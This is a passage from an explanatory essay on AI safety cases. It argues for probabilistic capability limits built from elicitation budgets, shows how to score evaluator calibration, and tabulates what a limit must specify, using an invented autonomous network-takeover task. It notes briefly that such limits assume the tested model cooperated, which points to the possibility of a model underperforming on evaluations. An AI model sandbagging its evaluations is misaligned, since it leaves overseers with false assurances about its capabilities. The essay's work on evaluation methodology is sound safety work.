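*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a developer might claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". As evidence, the example cites training that makes the model refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. But a model that refuses may still be able to cause harm, and people may use it in ways that weren't tested. A strict guarantee can work for a very limited system, such as a chess program that can only output legal moves, but nobody has a way to support one for a general model that anyone may modify.

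A probabilistic limit is less ambitious. Testers might spend $1 million on elicitation, record how performance rose with spending, and forecast performance at $10 million or $100 million, with a margin for better methods. The developer would act if the upper end of the forecast crossed an agreed level. This approach depends on performance rising with spending in some regular pattern. If it doesn't, developers should leave larger margins or wait.

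Such forecasts can also be scored. If an evaluator states 20 upper limits at 95% confidence, about one should be exceeded. If the stated confidence were right and the failures were independent, four or more would be exceeded less than 2% of the time, so such a record would show that the evaluator was overconfident.

A limit that people can check and use has to name at least six things. The example in the table is invented.

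| Part of the statement | Example | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System | one set of weights, with a browser and code tools | People apply the limit to the next version |
| Task | taking over a specified test network without human help | People argue over whether a partial success counts |
| Permitted changes | any prompt or scaffold, but no further training | Somebody fine-tunes the model |
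| Budget | 100 attempts at $100 each | A richer attacker makes 10,000 attempts |
| Confidence | 90% that the chance of any success is below 10% | Readers take the limit as certain |
| Expiry | four months, or the first scaffold that clearly beats those tested | The limit outlives its evidence |

Even this modest statement takes work to support. The chance of any success in 100 attempts stays below 10% only if the success rate per attempt is about 0.1% or less. To show that at 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 3,000 failures in a row, which would cost $300,000, or 30 times the attacker's budget. If they also think there is a 5% chance that a permitted scaffold they missed would do better, they should claim no more than about 90% confidence. They should also state that they assume the model cooperated.

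A limit's expiry date depends on what the limit covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030, so a limit on future models should expire much sooner than one on fixed weights. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs a limit that will hold for years, because it can't withdraw the model when the limit expires.
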